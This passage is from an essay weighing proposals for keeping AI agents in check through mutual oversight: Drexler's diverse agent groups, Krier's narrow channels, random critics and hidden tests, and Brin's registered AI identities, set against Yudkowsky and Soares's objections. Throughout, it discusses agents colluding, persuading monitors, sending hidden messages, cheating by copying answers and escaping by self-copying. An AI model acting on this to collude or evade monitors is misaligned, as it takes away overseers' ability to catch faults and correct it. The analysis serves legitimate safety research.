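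The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest systems, so that roughly ten minds would decide almost everything. By that count, Drexler's "many agents" would number about ten, however many copies are running. Even ten may be too high for Yudkowsky and Soares. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, holds that it hardly matters whether one AI or a collection carries out a plan against humanity.

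Approval from a thousand copies should count as approval from one source, but some restrictions still work on copies. A designer can keep them from exchanging new information, or deny them a shared clock so that they can't time their actions together. The designer can also save a copy's state and rerun it many times with small changes to see when the copy begins to deceive.

### Narrow channels and constant tests

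Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, defended Drexler's side in an August 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute. He argues that some agents will probably be badly trained or deliberately malicious, whatever the best developers do, so a company should build safety into the software around the agents as well as into the models. The company can add a checker or remove a permission in an afternoon, whereas fixing a model's behaviour may require another training run.

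In Krier's design, each message between agents first goes through a one-way channel to a critic that the system picks at random. Some channels might carry only a yes or a no. Some agents would have no memory, so other agents couldn't build a relationship with them. A verifier would also examine how an agent reached its answer. If an agent got the right result by breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and copying the answers, the verifier would reject the result.

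Krier rejects critics' objection that a clever enough agent would persuade its monitors, comparing it to the belief that a fast enough car can ignore a speed bump. An agent can only persuade others if it can communicate with them, and the designer decides how much it can communicate. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit, so a thousand verdicts carry about as much information as one short sentence, and an agent without memory can't combine them into a message.

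The comparison holds for verdicts but less well for the work being checked. A checker has to read the design or the code, which may run to thousands of lines, and the staple maker hid its offer in the design. Narrowing that channel would give the checker less to check. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models trained separately can already send each other hidden messages, and Krier agrees that hidden messages need more research. In the METR case, agents coordinated across separate environments, which suggests that real barriers may have more gaps than their designers expect.

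Krier also wants agents to be unable to tell tests from real work. If any task might be a test and any colleague might be a duplicate, the sensible policy is to behave as if someone is always watching. Suppose *p* is the share of apparent opportunities to collude that are tests, *L* is what an agent loses by failing one, and *G* is what it gains from a real one. An agent that weighs the two will behave if

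*p* · *L* ≥ (1 − *p*) · *G*

If the gain and the loss are equal, half the opportunities must be tests. If a real opportunity is worth 100 times the loss, about 99% must be tests. The company can easily stage a faulty refund change, but staging a believable chance to take over the company is much harder. Krier adds that agents, unlike people, can't leave to join a competing game. That is true only while the company can stop them from copying themselves elsewhere.

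A middle position is to accept Drexler's argument for large, varied groups but agree with Yudkowsky about a debate between two very capable agents. A typical debate has only two agents, often copies of one model, and each knows the rules and reads everything the other writes. Of the safeguards Drexler lists, it has only one, which is that a single defector ruins the collusion.

A large group can do better if its designers also limit what each agent's work can affect. For example, agents might suggest where an ordinary program should look for a proof, while the program checks every step. Agents that collude could then slow the search but could not make the program accept a false proof. This is probably the safest role for an untrusted agent, but only some work can be done this way. A program could prove that the code never sends two payments with the same reference number, but not that the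 shop's refund policy is fair.

### Rivals with names and addresses

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, also wants AI systems to police one another, but he would give them lasting identities. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only competition among elites has ever restrained powerful people, as when lawyers expose other lawyers' errors and companies expose those of their competitors. He proposes a limited number of AI individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a "soul kernel", a record in a specific piece of hardware that others can query to confirm the AI's identity. Individuals that expose wrongdoing would earn more memory, computing power or physical resources. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity.

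Brin's main reason is that human regulators will not be fast enough to keep up with such systems, but rivals of the same kind might be. In *The future is not determined by AIs capabilities*, Brin (2026) again calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

His proposal is much closer to Madison's than Drexler's is, because it depends on each system having its own ambitions. It also conflicts with Drexler's list, because lasting names and reputations let agents return favours and retaliate against an informer. A company could reduce the conflict by letting only the overseer know who the agents are.

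Brin recognises that copies threaten his scheme, a problem Madison did not face because senators could not copy themselves. Brin warns against systems that spread without limit or merge into one, since neither kind leaves separate individuals to hold to account.

*Friendlier AI through politics*, an early reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AIs competing politely under civil rules have already agreed not to use force on one another, so somebody must first have solved the problem of making them behave. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a stronger objection. AIs might keep strict rules among themselves and still leave people out, much as a farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. The AIs could inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trust. People could do neither, so they would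 have little to offer as partners.

Brin's historical argument doesn't answer this objection, because the rivals in his examples were all people. Powerful groups have often followed rules among themselves while taking from outsiders. But the objection also depends on people having no leverage left, and Brin wants to set up the competition before that happens.

### What would settle the disagreement

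The easiest open question to study is how similar the agents will be. The evidence so far slightly favours the pessimists, since more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and mixed pairs in the simulated market colluded about as much as identical ones. Drexler's case would be stronger if models from different developers kept exposing faults planted in one another's work as they grew more capable. The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's case would be two agents with different developers, no shared history and no prospect of meeting again that failed to report faults in each other's work but reported the same faults in work by people, because neither fear of retaliation nor a shared blind spot would explain the difference.

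Narrow channels might also make the agents much less useful. Krier expects companies to accept some loss of performance in return for reliability, as they do when they install security software on employees' computers. Safety may suffer too, because checkers with less information can miss faults such as the double refund. A company could run the same projects with open and restricted channels and compare how many faults each team catches. If the restricted teams catch nearly as many, Krier is right about the trade-off. If companies keep widening the channels to get work done, the design will fail in practice even if it is sound in theory.

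The third dispute is about whether a weaker checker can judge stronger work. Krier and Christiano think checking work is usually much easier than producing it, and Krier would have several different small models each check one narrow part. Yudkowsky replies that someone in the thirteenth century could study the plans of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out. He and Soares also see a dilemma in choosing a monitor, which has to be clever enough to understand the other system's tricks but not so clever that it might betray people itself.

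Krier's approach avoids the dilemma only where the work divides into parts that a weak model can check. Debate experiments gave mixed results for weaker judges. A better test would be to have increasingly strong agents hide faults from the same set of checkers. If the checkers keep catching the same share of faults as the agents get stronger, weak checkers may be enough. If that share falls steadily, Yudkowsky's worry applies well before agents come close to superintelligence. Even this test would leave out advice whose effects take years to appear, since two advisers who agree on everything people can check this year might still disagree about the next five years.

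None of these measures restrains the people who design the system. Krier admits that a badly chosen target can corrupt the rules as easily as it corrupts an agent, and asks whom such a system answers to. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, agrees that competition among AIs needs rules and referees, and expects politics to supply them. Drexler warns in his 2025 restatement that the people who deploy AI may be incompetent or malicious, which good behaviour by the agents would not fix.

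The most informative evidence would come from cases where a check costs the company running it money. If a red-team agent's objection delays a profitable release and the company leaves the agent's powers alone afterwards, the opposition is real. If the company quietly loosens the rules after each delay, its agents oppose one another only when that suits the company. Letting the agents write the rules and run the channels themselves would be more worrying still, because a colluding group could build in a way around them.
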